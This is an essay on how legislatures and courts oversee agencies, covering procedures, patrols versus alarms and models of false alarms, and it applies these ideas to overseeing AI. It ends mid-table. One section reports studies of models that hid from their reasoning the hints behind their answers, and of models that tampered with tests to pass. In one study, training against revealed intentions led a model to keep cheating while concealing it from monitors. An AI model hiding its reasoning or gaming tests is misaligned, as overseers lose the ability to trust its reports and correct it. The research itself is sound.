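Legislators can effectively limit what an agency decides only if they know what they want to rule out. In articles from 1987 and 1989, McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress can also steer an agency through rules about how it decides, even if legislators never learn enough to judge the decision. They doubted that Congress could rely on correcting the agency afterwards, because a rule is hard to reverse once it has taken effect.

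Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its final choice. For a dust limit this can take years. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast see the delay as useful to Congress. Foundry owners and unions learn of the plan while the old rule is still in force and complain to their representatives. A committee can then question the agency or threaten its budget before there is a new rule for the president to protect. Legislators also learn from the comments who expects to lose and how much they mind, without having to find out for themselves.

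Procedures can also favour one side across many decisions without dictating any particular one. A company that wants to sell a new drug must prove that it is safe and effective, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is uncertain. OSHA must show that a substance endangers workers before restricting it, so employers can go on using it until then. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a strict limit on benzene because OSHA had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk.

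The right to sue has a similar effect. The 1970 Act lets anyone who may be harmed by a new standard challenge it in court within sixty days, so OSHA has to consider possible lawsuits from both the union and the industry. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call such design "deck-stacking". Congress gives the groups it meant to help enough evidence, time and legal standing to defend their share of the bargain, and the agency then faces roughly the same pressures as the legislators did when they passed the law. If circumstances change, those groups change their demands and the agency adjusts its policy without a new vote in Congress.

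This theory may overstate how deliberately Congress designed these procedures. The 1946 Act applies to nearly all agencies, so it cannot by itself favour dust-exposed workers in one case and drug companies in another. Judges also developed some of the most demanding requirements.

The political scientist Steven Balla published a direct test in 1998. He studied a 1989 law that changed how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. Congress wanted to move money from surgeons and other specialists to primary-care doctors. If notice and comment stacked the deck as the theory predicts, the agency that set the fees should have been more responsive to comments from primary-care doctors. Balla found that it was, if anything, more responsive to the specialists who stood to lose.

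Balla studied only one set of rules, and primary-care doctors may have had less to ask for because the agency's proposal already gave them most of what Congress intended. His result still counts against the idea that a right to comment reliably helps the people Congress wanted to help, though it doesn't show whether the procedure provided information or caused delay.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that even if an advocacy campaign sends an agency a million copies of the same letter, the agency's lawyers will concentrate on detailed submissions from companies that are likely to sue. This favors a construction firm that can afford such a submission over children with asthma. Procedures also accumulate. When the EPA revised its limit for fine particles in the air in 2024, it took three years to change one number, dealt with 700,000 comments and published an explanation about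 200 pages long.

### When the overseer sees only part of the work

A court that reviews such a rule checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and alternatives and gave adequate reasons based on the record, the file of evidence and comments it had before it. The court does not decide what the limit should be. This is called hard-look review, and the Supreme Court developed it in cases from 1971 and 1983. In the 1983 case, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars because it thought motorists would unfasten the belts. The Court found that the agency had not even considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the justices could identify without knowing how many lives airbags save.

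A judge can easily see such a gap in the record, but not work that never enters the record. A simple case of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson shows how this skews the agency's effort. Let v be the agency's visible work and h its hidden work. The quality of the rule is 8√v + 8√h, so each kind of work improves the rule, but each additional unit improves it less. The agency cares about quality, but the work reduces its payoff by (v + h)².

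Left alone, the agency would do one unit each of visible and hidden work, because the two are equally useful. If a court insists on more visible work, the agency does less hidden work. It adds hidden work only while the gain in quality from an extra unit, 4/√h, exceeds the extra cost, 2(v + h). More visible work raises that cost, so the agency stops sooner.

| | Visible work | Hidden work | Quality | Cost to agency | Quality minus cost |
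|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Mildly demanding court | 1.86 | 0.64 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| Very demanding court | 3.75 | 0.25 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 3.5 |
| Very demanding court that sees all the work | 1.48 | 1.48 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 10.7 |

The very demanding court gets a better rule, but the agency's work is divided inefficiently. The agency uses four units of its work budget to produce a quality of 19.5, when the same four units split evenly between visible and hidden work would have produced 22.6. The court can work out how much hidden work the agency will do, and it approves the rule because the total is just good enough, but it has no way to ask for work it cannot see.

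Oversight can make the outcome worse even though it raises the quality of every rule that gets through. Suppose the agency could keep an old rule that is worth 5 to it and to society. Without oversight, it would write the new rule, and society would get a quality of 16. Under the very demanding court, writing the new rule would leave the agency with only 3.5, so it gives up and society keeps the old rule worth 5. A milder court would have done some good. This example assumes that slack is the problem and that the agency's extra effort is no loss to society.

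If drift is the problem, the court may share society's standards, and the effort to meet them may use up resources that society needs elsewhere. The very demanding court approves a new rule only if its quality is at least 19.5, because that is what the old rule is worth to it. After subtracting the resources used to reach that quality, society is left with 3.5. Forbidding the new rule would have left society with 19.5, and the agency's unsupervised rule would have been worth 12.

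In this model, an agency has no reason to hide its work to avoid further demands, because the court cannot credibly reject a rule that it prefers to the old one. If all the work were visible, as in the last row of the table, the agency could satisfy the same court at little more than half the cost. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore recommend helping overseers understand more and making disclosure cheaper, rather than forcing agencies to disclose.

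The result depends on the agency wanting a good rule too. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson say their analysis may not fit an agency whose main goals the overseer finds objectionable. An agent that cares only about approval would do hidden work only to make the visible part more convincing. This matters when people apply such procedures to AI systems, whose goals are also in doubt.

### Caputo's lessons for AI

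Caputo draws five lessons from administrative law for using AI systems to help govern AI, for example by deciding which models need a full safety evaluation.

Most generally, a principal can look for a balance between an agent's capability and its alignment. Congress and the courts lose the benefit of an agency if they interfere too much, but risk letting it pursue its own aims if they interfere too little. Caputo thinks AI governance faces the same trade-off but does not yet have the tools to find a good balance.

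Another approach is to delegate only for limited purposes and reserve some questions, as the intelligible-principle test and the major questions doctrine are meant to ensure. Caputo suggests that humans might set critical risk thresholds or rules for autonomous weapons themselves, or at least closely supervise AI systems that set them. The major questions doctrine seems the better model, since courts have not used the intelligible-principle test to strike down a delegation for ninety years. But the tariff case shows how hard it is to say in advance which questions are major. Similarly, if a developer tells an AI agent to ask before doing anything important, the agent still has to decide what is important.

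Caputo also recommends public participation. An AI system that makes a governance decision should have to take comments and respond to them, both because the people affected may have information it lacks and because they have a claim to be heard. The Medicare case suggests that somebody would have to check whose comments influenced the decision. An AI system could at least read every comment, which removes one excuse for considering only those from people likely to sue.

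More optimistically, relying on a more competent agent is often sensible. Congress could not do the work of its agencies without becoming a different kind of body. Caputo gives the example of a company that lets an AI system decide where to direct its safety testers. The system may be better than the company's managers at weighing large amounts of data and less attached to their favored theories. The managers can still require explanations and approve any large shift themselves.

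Caputo argues that process can partly make up for a lack of understanding, a lesson that matters most when the agent is far more capable than its overseer. A court that cannot tell whether a dust limit is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its reasons. People could require the same of AI systems, and they might learn even more by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

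Caputo admits that the fit is imperfect, offers no formal rules for when to delegate, and warns that the law itself is changing. Within a year, the Court overruled the precedent the paper cites for the independence of agencies. A more basic difference is that a separate court can strike down an agency's rule, while an AI system used inside a company has no such court unless somebody sets one up.

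### Do stated reasons reveal the real ones?

An agent's stated reasons can help an overseer in two ways. They may contain an argument that she can check for herself, as the justices did in the airbag case, and then it matters little whether that argument actually persuaded the agency. They may also be evidence of why the agent acted, and so of what it will do when nobody is checking, but only if they are the agent's real reasons.

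Courts are much better at the first kind of check. They reject justifications that an agency's lawyers think up after the decision, but this rule cannot stop officials from writing a respectable reason into the record beforehand. In 2019 the Supreme Court did reject one such reason as contrived. The Secretary of Commerce had said that he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help protect minority voters. Internal documents and testimony showed that he had wanted the question long before anyone mentioned this purpose, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. Courts rarely see such evidence, and the official explanation alone would not have revealed the problem.

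*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, also by Caputo, is more doubtful than the earlier paper on this point. Written reasons make experts accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they actually did. People often do not know why they reached a judgement, and practised officials learn to write explanations that survive review. The article adds that language models can give plausible explanations that do not reflect what produced their answers.

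In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

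The same researchers trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit this almost every time, but in most of these tasks their explanations mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the results show that a model can write a detailed, orderly explanation that leaves out what decided its answer.

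A chain of thought can still be useful evidence. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program. A weaker model that read its reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in the same year that models struggled to hide their intentions when a task was so hard that they had to write out the steps. Reading the chain of thought is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than the use of a one-line hint, which a model can easily leave unmentioned. This advantage may shrink if more capable models need to write out fewer of their steps.

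The OpenAI researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing it in the reasoning that the researchers could see. This resembles what Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson predict for an agency under review, except that their agency shares its overseer's goal of good work and the model did not. An overseer who wants honest reasons may therefore do better to read them without rewarding or punishing what they contain. Courts, by contrast, regularly strike down rules for bad reasoning.

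An overseer can test an AI system more thoroughly than a court can test an agency in one respect. An engineer can run a model a thousand times, with and without a particular fact, and see whether its answer changes, while a judge cannot ask OSHA to decide on silica again with one study removed from the file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends such tests, along with comparing every citation in an explanation with the record. Neither check relies on the model's stated reasons being accurate, but the first requires someone to suspect which fact mattered before removing it.

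## Police patrols and fire alarms: two ways to watch an agent

A rule about how an agency must make decisions has little effect if nobody notices when the agency breaks it. In the 1970s most scholars thought Congress was not watching the agencies. Its committees rarely examined most agencies' work, and in 1968 the political scientist John Bibby had called oversight Congress's "neglected function".

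Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied in 1984 that these scholars had counted only one kind of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for departures from congressional goals. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and investigates when someone complains. A developer who reads a random sample of an AI agent's logs is using police-patrol oversight, while one who waits for users to report problems is using fire-alarm oversight.

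### Why legislators prefer alarms

Suppose OSHA makes 1,000 decisions in a year, 20 of which depart from what Congress wanted, and a committee's staff have time to examine 50. A random sample of 50 will contain one bad decision on average, so the staff will typically spend nearly all their time on decisions that were fine and miss 19 of the 20 bad ones. Employers and unions already follow the decisions that affect them. If they bring the bad ones to the committee, its staff can concentrate on those, and the people complaining do most of the searching. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) similarly defines a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that the principal gets with little or no effort or expense.

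McCubbins and Schwartz also thought that alarms bring legislators more credit. A member who spends a month on patrol may correct an error that harmed nobody in her district, whereas one who answers a complaint gains a grateful constituent. Complaints also help when the law is vague. If a statute requires protection "to the extent feasible", a staff member on patrol may not know whether a particular dust limit goes against Congress's wishes, and the legislators themselves may not know until the people affected object.

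McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly chosen fire alarms, which took less effort and were more rewarding, and that the scholars had mistaken this choice for neglect. They expected Congress to rely mostly on alarms while keeping some patrols.

But what is best for legislators may miss some failures, because an alarm depends on somebody knowing that he has lost something and caring enough to complain. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast, who points out that people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when it wrongly grants one. A foundry worker who breathes too much silica may feel nothing for ten years, and so not know that he has anything to complain about.

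### Audits, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Many oversight arrangements combine patrols and alarms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is on patrol when it decides on its own to examine a programme, and responds to an alarm when it examines one because a member of Congress has passed on constituents' complaints.

Inspectors general audit programmes and investigate wrongdoing inside departments, and report to both the head of the department and Congress. Their routine audits are patrols, though they also run hotlines for complaints. The same audit can act as an alarm at the next step in the chain of delegation, because a congressional committee that receives a critical report learns of a problem without having looked for it.

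A lawsuit against an agency is a fire alarm that goes to a judge. Once legislators have granted the right to sue, it requires almost nothing more from them, but it also gives them little to take credit for. A newspaper investigation can alert Congress too, though Congress contributes only by passing laws that give reporters access to official records. Whistleblowers inside an agency can report work that no outsider would see, and Congress can encourage them by protecting them from dismissal.

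Members of Congress also employ caseworkers, who help constituents with problems like a missing pension payment or a delayed passport. The Fulcrum's *Fixing Congressional Oversight Starts With Caseworkers* (2025) argues that caseworkers already know in detail how government programmes go wrong, and that Congress could use them much more in oversight. One complaint about a late payment is just a case to resolve, but 400 complaints spread across different members' offices may point to a failing programme, if somebody puts them together.

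### The Firestone tyres

In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres began to peel off at high speed. Many of the tyres were on the Ford Explorer, a popular sport-utility vehicle, which could roll over when a tread came off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was responsible for finding such defects, and Congress for overseeing the agency.

A group of injury lawyers and a safety consultant recognised the pattern in 1996. According to a 2001 *New York Times* investigation, they did not tell the regulator for about four years because they feared an official inquiry might find nothing and weaken their lawsuits. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, who researched claims for the insurer State Farm, emailed NHTSA about 21 tread failures, but the agency did not open an investigation. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia. It did not tell NHTSA, and the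 law at the time did not require it to.

In February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report on the crashes. Viewers contacted NHTSA with similar stories, and the agency opened an investigation in May. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres in August, and congressional committees held hearings in September. By then the public had learned of more than a hundred deaths, as Feinstein (2018) recounts in *Congress in the Administrative State*. The three main television networks ran 110 evening news stories on the subject between July and September.

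Congress therefore took up the matter four years after the lawyers had spotted the pattern and two years after Boyden's email. The right to sue should have served as an alarm, but it gave some of the best-informed people a reason to keep quiet. Boyden did raise an alarm, but he raised it with the agency, and nobody in Congress had any reason to ask what the agency had done about it.

Congress passed the TREAD Act within weeks of the deaths making the news. The act required NHTSA to set up a system by mid-2002 for collecting and analysing manufacturers' data on accident claims. Congress had responded to an alarm by ordering a patrol, since the agency would now examine claims continuously instead of waiting for someone like Boyden to write in.

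After the 2000 election, officials friendlier to the industry took over NHTSA, and the work fell behind. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the delay in January 2002, as did members of a House subcommittee at a hearing the following month. NHTSA finished the first phase nine months after the hearing. In 2004 it ordered the first recall from the new system, and the law's main sponsor, Representative Fred Upton, issued a press release about a recall of Firestone tyres on another Ford model. His wish for credit fits McCubbins and Schwartz's argument about what motivates legislators to oversee agencies.

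### What an overseer can infer from silence

Before 2000, few people in Congress had heard anything bad about NHTSA's work on tyres. Such silence may mean that an agency is doing its job, or that nobody has noticed its failures. To judge which is more likely, an overseer needs to know how often a real violation would lead to an alarm.

Suppose a legislator is responsible for 1,000 agencies and believes that 200 of them are violating the law. If alarms catch 90 per cent of violations and are never false, she will hear about 180 agencies. Of the 820 she doesn't hear about, 20 are violating the law, or 2.4 per cent, so she can be fairly confident that any one of them is complying.

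If alarms catch only 10 per cent of violations, she will hear about 20 agencies. Of the 980 she hears nothing about, 180, or 18.4 per cent, are violating the law. Her initial estimate was 20 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing from the silence.

The worse alarm system also produces fewer complaints, so an overseer who measured success by the absence of complaints would prefer it. Deterrence makes the two systems even harder to tell apart. If agencies know that alarms catch nine violations in ten, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 will risk one.

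| | Agencies violating the law | Alarms | Silent agencies | Violators among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms catch 10% | 200 | 20 | 980 | 180 (18.4%) |
| Alarms catch 90%, no deterrence | 200 | 180 | 820 | 20 (2.4%) |
| Alarms catch 90%, with deterrence | 50 | 45 | 955 | 5 (0.5%) |

With deterrence, the good system produces 45 alarms and lets five agencies get away with violations, while the bad one produces 20 alarms and lets 180 get away with them. An overseer who saw only the alarm counts might well conclude that agencies were behaving better under the bad system.

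She can find out by patrolling some of the agencies with no alarms. If she thoroughly inspects 100 of them at random, she should find about 18 violations under the bad system but probably one or none under the good system with deterrence. Even patrols that catch few violations can therefore show her how far to trust the absence of alarms, a benefit that the earlier comparison of costs left out.

### Was the Federal Trade Commission obedient?

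In a 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, Weingast and Moran developed their argument that an obedient agency needs no punishment. In the 1970s the FTC became much more active and proposed rules for whole industries. Around 1979 Congress held hostile hearings on the agency and then passed a law that restricted its powers. Many observers concluded that the FTC had been out of control until Congress finally noticed.

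Weingast and Moran thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted all along. The senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it had favoured an active FTC for most of the 1970s, but by 1979 many of them had left, and their successors wanted less regulation. Weingast and Moran also found statistically that the kinds of cases the FTC brought varied with the subcommittee's political leanings. On this reading, Congress had been quiet in earlier years because the FTC was doing what the subcommittee wanted, and the hearings came after the subcommittee's preferences changed.

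Moe disputed this in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, he argued that the study had left out the president. Politicians had long used the FTC to give jobs to their supporters. After a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed many of these people and made the agency active. Congress played little part, and some members resisted because they were losing jobs to hand out. Moe also considered the statistical results spurious.

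Moe doubted that Congress's tools for controlling agencies were as strong as the theory implied. If an agency enforces a law too weakly, cutting its budget will leave it with even less money for enforcement. New laws are hard to pass, and the president chooses the people who run the agency. Legislators also have more pressing business than most cases of drift, so they are likely to respond only to alarms about agencies already getting political attention. An agency may therefore have a lot of freedom as long as it stays out of the news, and the theory offered no way to tell how much.

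Moe's account of Nixon explains the start of the FTC's activism better than its end. In 1979 Congress forced the agency to retreat even though its chairman, a Carter appointee, was still an activist. But this does not prove that the FTC had been obeying the subcommittee in the years before. Senators, the president and the agency's staff may all have been responding to the same consumer movement. The subcommittee's views and the agency's cases would be correlated under either explanation, so evidence of what agencies do after Congress intervenes would help more.

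### Do agencies change after a hearing?

Feinstein studied 14,431 alleged "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012, ranging from late regulations to fraud by officials. Inspectors general reported more than four-fifths of them, and the rest came from GAO lists of management problems and from editorials in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. For each one, Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year and whether the same kind of problem recurred at the same agency in the year after that.

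Simply comparing infractions with and without hearings would be misleading, because some problems are easier to fix than others. The problems in the inspector general's 2002 report on NHTSA are an example. The agency fixed its late data system after a hearing. Legislators at the same hearing attacked its delay over a rule on tyre-pressure warnings, but that rule was still unfinished in September 2004, after a court had thrown out a weak version. NHTSA responded to a third criticism, about inconsistent recall decisions, without pressure from legislators. It kept overspending, which no legislator had complained about.

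Feinstein therefore matched each infraction that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. Both came from the same two-year Congress and the same subject category, and the agencies were as alike as possible in type of work, politics and the press attention they had received. Of the infractions that led to a hearing, 33.3 per cent came up again, compared with 40.9 per cent of those without one, a reduction of nearly a fifth.

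Hearings seem to make a difference, though a third of the problems recurred despite them. For the most politically contested infractions, such as those involving new regulations or the ethics of senior appointees, the estimated reduction was 14.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Feinstein notes that the study may understate the power of hearings, because an agency may correct a problem to avoid one.

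Feinstein's matching could not account for some factors, such as how much an issue mattered to donors or whether a committee chose a problem because it expected the agency to fix it. A problem also counts as solved if critics stop mentioning it, so an agency that learned to hide a problem would appear to have fixed it. Most importantly, the data include only infractions that somebody had already reported, so they cannot show how many violations nobody noticed. An overseer needs to know that number to judge what a lack of complaints means.

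### When committees investigate

Congress holds many oversight hearings. Feinstein counts a median of 221 critical hearings a year in the House and 82 in the Senate in recent Congresses. The trend is less clear. MacDonald (2023) documents a long decline in oversight and asks whether it extends to committees outside the study. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, counts a wider range of actions as oversight and concludes that Congress oversees much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. The two findings may well be compatible, since a committee can hold fewer hearings and do more oversight in other ways.

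The number of oversight hearings depends on elections as well as on how often agencies cause harm, so committees don't simply respond to alarms. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, counted the days that committees spent on oversight hearings from 1947 to 2010, an average of 292 a year in each chamber. Like earlier researchers, they found that committees held more hearings when the president belonged to the other party.

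More surprisingly, committees also held more hearings when their own party had just won the presidency. Each chamber then had about 85 more hearing days a year than when one party had controlled both the chamber and the presidency for longer. A former staff director told MacDonald and McGrath that an hour of hearings took perhaps a hundred hours of staff work, so even at four hours of hearings a day, each chamber would need about 34,000 more staff hours a year. The longer the other party had held the presidency, the larger the increase. Their model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after the other party has held the presidency for four years, and over 625 after twelve.

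MacDonald and McGrath think that committees are revisiting the previous president's policies. For example, when Bill Clinton took office in 1993 after twelve years of Republican presidents, Democratic committees could ask Democratic appointees to undo decisions they disliked. In a second data set, covering 1999 to 2011, committees in such periods held about 9 per cent more hearings involving agencies that shared their politics than involving other agencies. MacDonald and McGrath did not measure whether the agencies then changed their policies. But the pattern suggests that committees wait until an agency is likely to listen. If so, some people who raise an alarm must wait for an election before anyone acts on it.

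Another of their examples shows an alarm working much as McCubbins and Schwartz described. A nurse called a committee's staff about a drug that built up to toxic levels in patients with kidney problems, a danger the label did not mention. Some people had died. The nurse knew whom to call because a committee member from her state was well known in health care. The Food and Drug Administration resisted at first, then changed the label. A committee staff member thought the agency gave way partly because it feared the committee, which was already running many other investigations. If so, the committee's other work made this alarm more effective.

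### Who does the work after an alarm

A legislator usually needs more than a complaint to challenge an agency. Someone has to read the studies, find the weak points in the agency's argument and draft questions for a hearing. In *What Happens After the Alarm* (2008), Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists do much of this work for legislators who already agree with them.

Hall and Miler studied the EPA's 1997 decision to tighten its limits on smog and soot. Industry groups had complained to Congress about the cost, while health and environmental groups defended the proposal. Hall and Miler interviewed fifteen of the main lobbyists and asked how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted each member's arguments for or against the rule in letters and at five hearings. Some members said nothing, while one made 40 arguments against it.

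Industry lobbyists had more than three times as many contacts with firm allies as with uncommitted members, and almost six times as many as with opponents. The health and environmental groups also favoured their allies. This suggests that lobbyists were not mainly trying to change minds, or they would have concentrated on undecided members. Members who heard more often from allied lobbyists made more arguments, even after Hall and Miler allowed for the members' views, committee positions and district conditions. Campaign contributions from industry had no such effect.

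Industry still had the advantage, with about twice as many contacts as the other side. Reports at the time put its spending on the issue at more than $40 million. The study covers one unusually prominent rule, and lobbyists may have contacted the members they expected to be active, although Hall and Miler's statistical tests gave no sign of this. The results suggest that giving everyone a right to complain is not enough, because a group that can follow its complaint with staff work is more likely to get a response than one that can only report the harm.

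### Why overseers leave the work to others

Congress contains many possible overseers, and each may hope that another will act. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows that this can happen even if they all want the same thing from the agency. In the model, each principal can pay for an audit that may reveal what the agency is hiding, and all of them learn the result.

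Two committees that oversee the same agency can both lose when each leaves auditing to the other. For example, each might gain 10 from learning the truth about the agency, while an audit costs 6 and has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. A committee that paid for the audit alone could expect a benefit of only 5, so neither will do it. Yet the combined expected benefit is 10, so a single overseer with the same total interest would pay for the audit.

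Gailmard also finds that better auditing methods can make oversight worse. Suppose an audit costs only 2 and finds the truth 72 per cent of the time. If one committee audits, the other still gains slightly more than 2 by auditing as well, so both do, and together they find the truth 92 per cent of the time. If the success rate of an audit rises to 75 per cent, the second committee would gain slightly less than 2, so only one committee audits, and the chance of finding the truth falls to 75 per cent. After costs, the committees' combined benefit falls from 14.4 to 13.

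Private rewards can reduce the problem. A legislator who gains publicity from exposing waste may investigate even when other members share the policy benefits. Some oversight may therefore happen only because legislators hope to get credit for it, the same motive that McCubbins and Schwartz thought drew them towards alarms. But this motive also steers them towards failures that attract television coverage.

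Committees may stay silent for a different reason, according to Feinstein. A committee can hold a hearing, but if the agency ignores the hearing, the committee needs the rest of Congress to pass a law. If the committee's members disagree with the majority in Congress, a hearing might prompt a law they like even less than the agency's conduct. Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when a committee's politics were close to those of its chamber. The House subcommittee that questioned NHTSA so sharply in 2002 also had authority over the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but held no hearings on it that year, although consumer groups were criticising the agency heavily.

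Feinstein recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one can act when another prefers not to. In Gailmard's model, that could lead each committee to do less oversight. Feinstein's remedy seems right when committees stay silent for political reasons, since a second committee may have different views. When the committees agree about the agency but find oversight tedious, making one of them clearly responsible would probably work better.

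Even a willing overseer needs staff. R Street's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*, an undated commentary from an American think tank, put committee staff at 33 per cent below their 1994 level and staff at support agencies such as the GAO at 39 per cent below. Alarms cannot fully replace these people, because someone has to investigate when an alarm comes in.

The people an agency's watchers might embarrass may be able to remove those watchers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including those at the Labor Department, which contains OSHA, and the Transportation Department, which contains NHTSA. The law required him to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined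 to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

The inspectors general's offices still exist, and their auditors still write reports. Inspectors general supplied most of the infractions in Feinstein's data, so if their successors are more reluctant to criticise the president's appointees, committees will receive fewer critical reports and could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the agencies.

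## When an overseer can trust an alarm

A committee that hears a complaint has to decide whether to believe it. A foundry owner who says a new dust limit will close his plant may be right, or may just not want to pay for ventilation. A union that calls the same limit too weak may have read the medical evidence correctly, or may want leverage in wage negotiations. Legislators can't easily tell which, and they rely on complaints largely because they have trouble judging such questions themselves.

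Even a modest rate of false alarms can make alarms hard to use. Suppose that 50 of an agency's 1,000 decisions (5 per cent) violate its mandate, and that people report all of them. If people also complain about 20 per cent of the 950 proper decisions, the committee receives 240 alarms, 190 of them false, so only 21 per cent are true. If people complain about only 2 per cent of the proper decisions, there are 19 false alarms, and 72 per cent of all alarms are true.

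Every violation leads to an alarm in both cases, but the committee may not be able to act on it. If an investigation takes 1 unit of resources and correcting a violation is worth 4, investigating an alarm returns about 0.8 units on average with the higher rate of false alarms and 2.9 with the lower one. Because 0.8 is less than the 1 unit an investigation takes, the committee would do better to ignore all the alarms at the higher rate, and the 50 violations would go uncorrected even though someone had reported each of them.

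Some false alarms are honest mistakes. Others are lies or exaggerations, and how many of those a committee hears depends on what people can gain by misleading it.

### A model of alarms and lies

Lupia and McCubbins built their 1994 model to find out when a legislator can learn from someone she has no particular reason to trust. They treat the legislature as a single principal. She has to choose between an agency's proposal and the existing policy, and she knows what the existing policy does but not what the proposal would do. An alarm-raiser knows both. He may be an outsider, or he may be the agency itself, describing its own proposal. Events happen in this order:

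1. The agency makes a proposal, which may cost it time and money.
2. The alarm-raiser tells the principal that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for her than the existing policy. He may lie.
3. A verifier, meaning a second informed source, reveals the truth with probability v. If this exposes a lie, the alarm-raiser pays a penalty, t.
4. The principal may pay to inspect the proposal herself.
5. She accepts the proposal or keeps the existing policy.

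The message is the model's fire alarm, and the inspection is its police patrol.

Lupia and McCubbins give a numerical example that fits the dust rule if their figures are multiplied by ten. On the scale from 0 to 10, the existing rule is 2 and the principal wants 5. The agency wants 1 and proposes it, but as far as she knows, the proposal could be anywhere on the scale. A proposal picked at random would be 2.5 away from her ideal on average, while the existing rule is 3 away. It is therefore reasonable for her to accept, but when she does, she gets the rule the agency wanted, which is 4 away from her ideal.

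The example now includes an alarm-raiser who also wants 1, but the principal thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he wants 5, as she does. He tells her that the proposal is better, and she believes him because she now expects the new rule to be only about 1.7 away from her ideal.

His message also makes her less willing to check. Before she heard it, she thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the proposal was worse than the existing rule, by 1 point on average, so an inspection was worth up to 0.4 points. Afterwards she puts that chance at about 8 per cent, so an inspection is worth less than 0.08. If an inspection costs 0.2, she would have inspected and rejected the proposal without his message, but after hearing it she does not inspect. An informant whom she mostly trusts, but should not, can therefore leave her worse off than having no informant.

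Finally, suppose the alarm-raiser faces an expected penalty of 1 for lying. Lying would move the rule from 2 to 1, which is worth only 1 to him, so he gains nothing by it. He says "worse", and she keeps the existing rule. She avoids a mistake even though he still has different goals and she still knows nothing about dust.

She still hasn't got the rule she wanted, since 2 is 3 away from 5. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) explains that she gets her ideal policy only if she knows enough to accept it and the agency finds it worth proposing. Knowing enough to reject bad proposals ensures only that she does no worse than the existing policy. It may also improve what she is offered, because an agency that expects her to reject bad proposals has less reason to make them.

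### When a lie pays

In another of their examples, an informant receives 19 if the principal accepts proposal X, 24 if she accepts proposal Y, and 11 if she rejects the agency's proposal. Suppose both proposals would be bad for her. If he gets her to accept the proposal by calling it "better", he gains 8 if it is X and 13 if it is Y. If every lie reduces his payoff by 10, he will lie about Y but not about X.

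A principal who knows about this penalty can conclude only that "better" is either true or a lie worth more than 10 to the person telling it. Penalties therefore deter small lies first. On the dust scale, she could rule out a proposal slightly worse than the existing rule, but not a much worse one that the alarm-raiser badly wanted.

Few real liars can be sure that someone will expose them. A lie can benefit the informant only if the gain exceeds t times v, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the chance is 50 per cent, a penalty of 10 gives an expected penalty of 5. Either gain is larger than that, so the informant will lie about both proposals. Deterring both lies would then take a penalty of more than 26, or more than 130 if only one lie in ten were exposed.

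Those figures apply if the lie is exposed after the principal has decided, so the liar keeps his gain. In the model, however, the verifier reports before the principal decides, so an exposed lie fails and the liar is also penalised. With a 50 per cent chance of early exposure, the informant's expected gain from lying about X falls to 4, less than the expected penalty of 5, so the lie is no longer worthwhile.

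| When lies come to light | Expected gain from lying about X | Expected gain from lying about Y | Expected penalty | Lies worth telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
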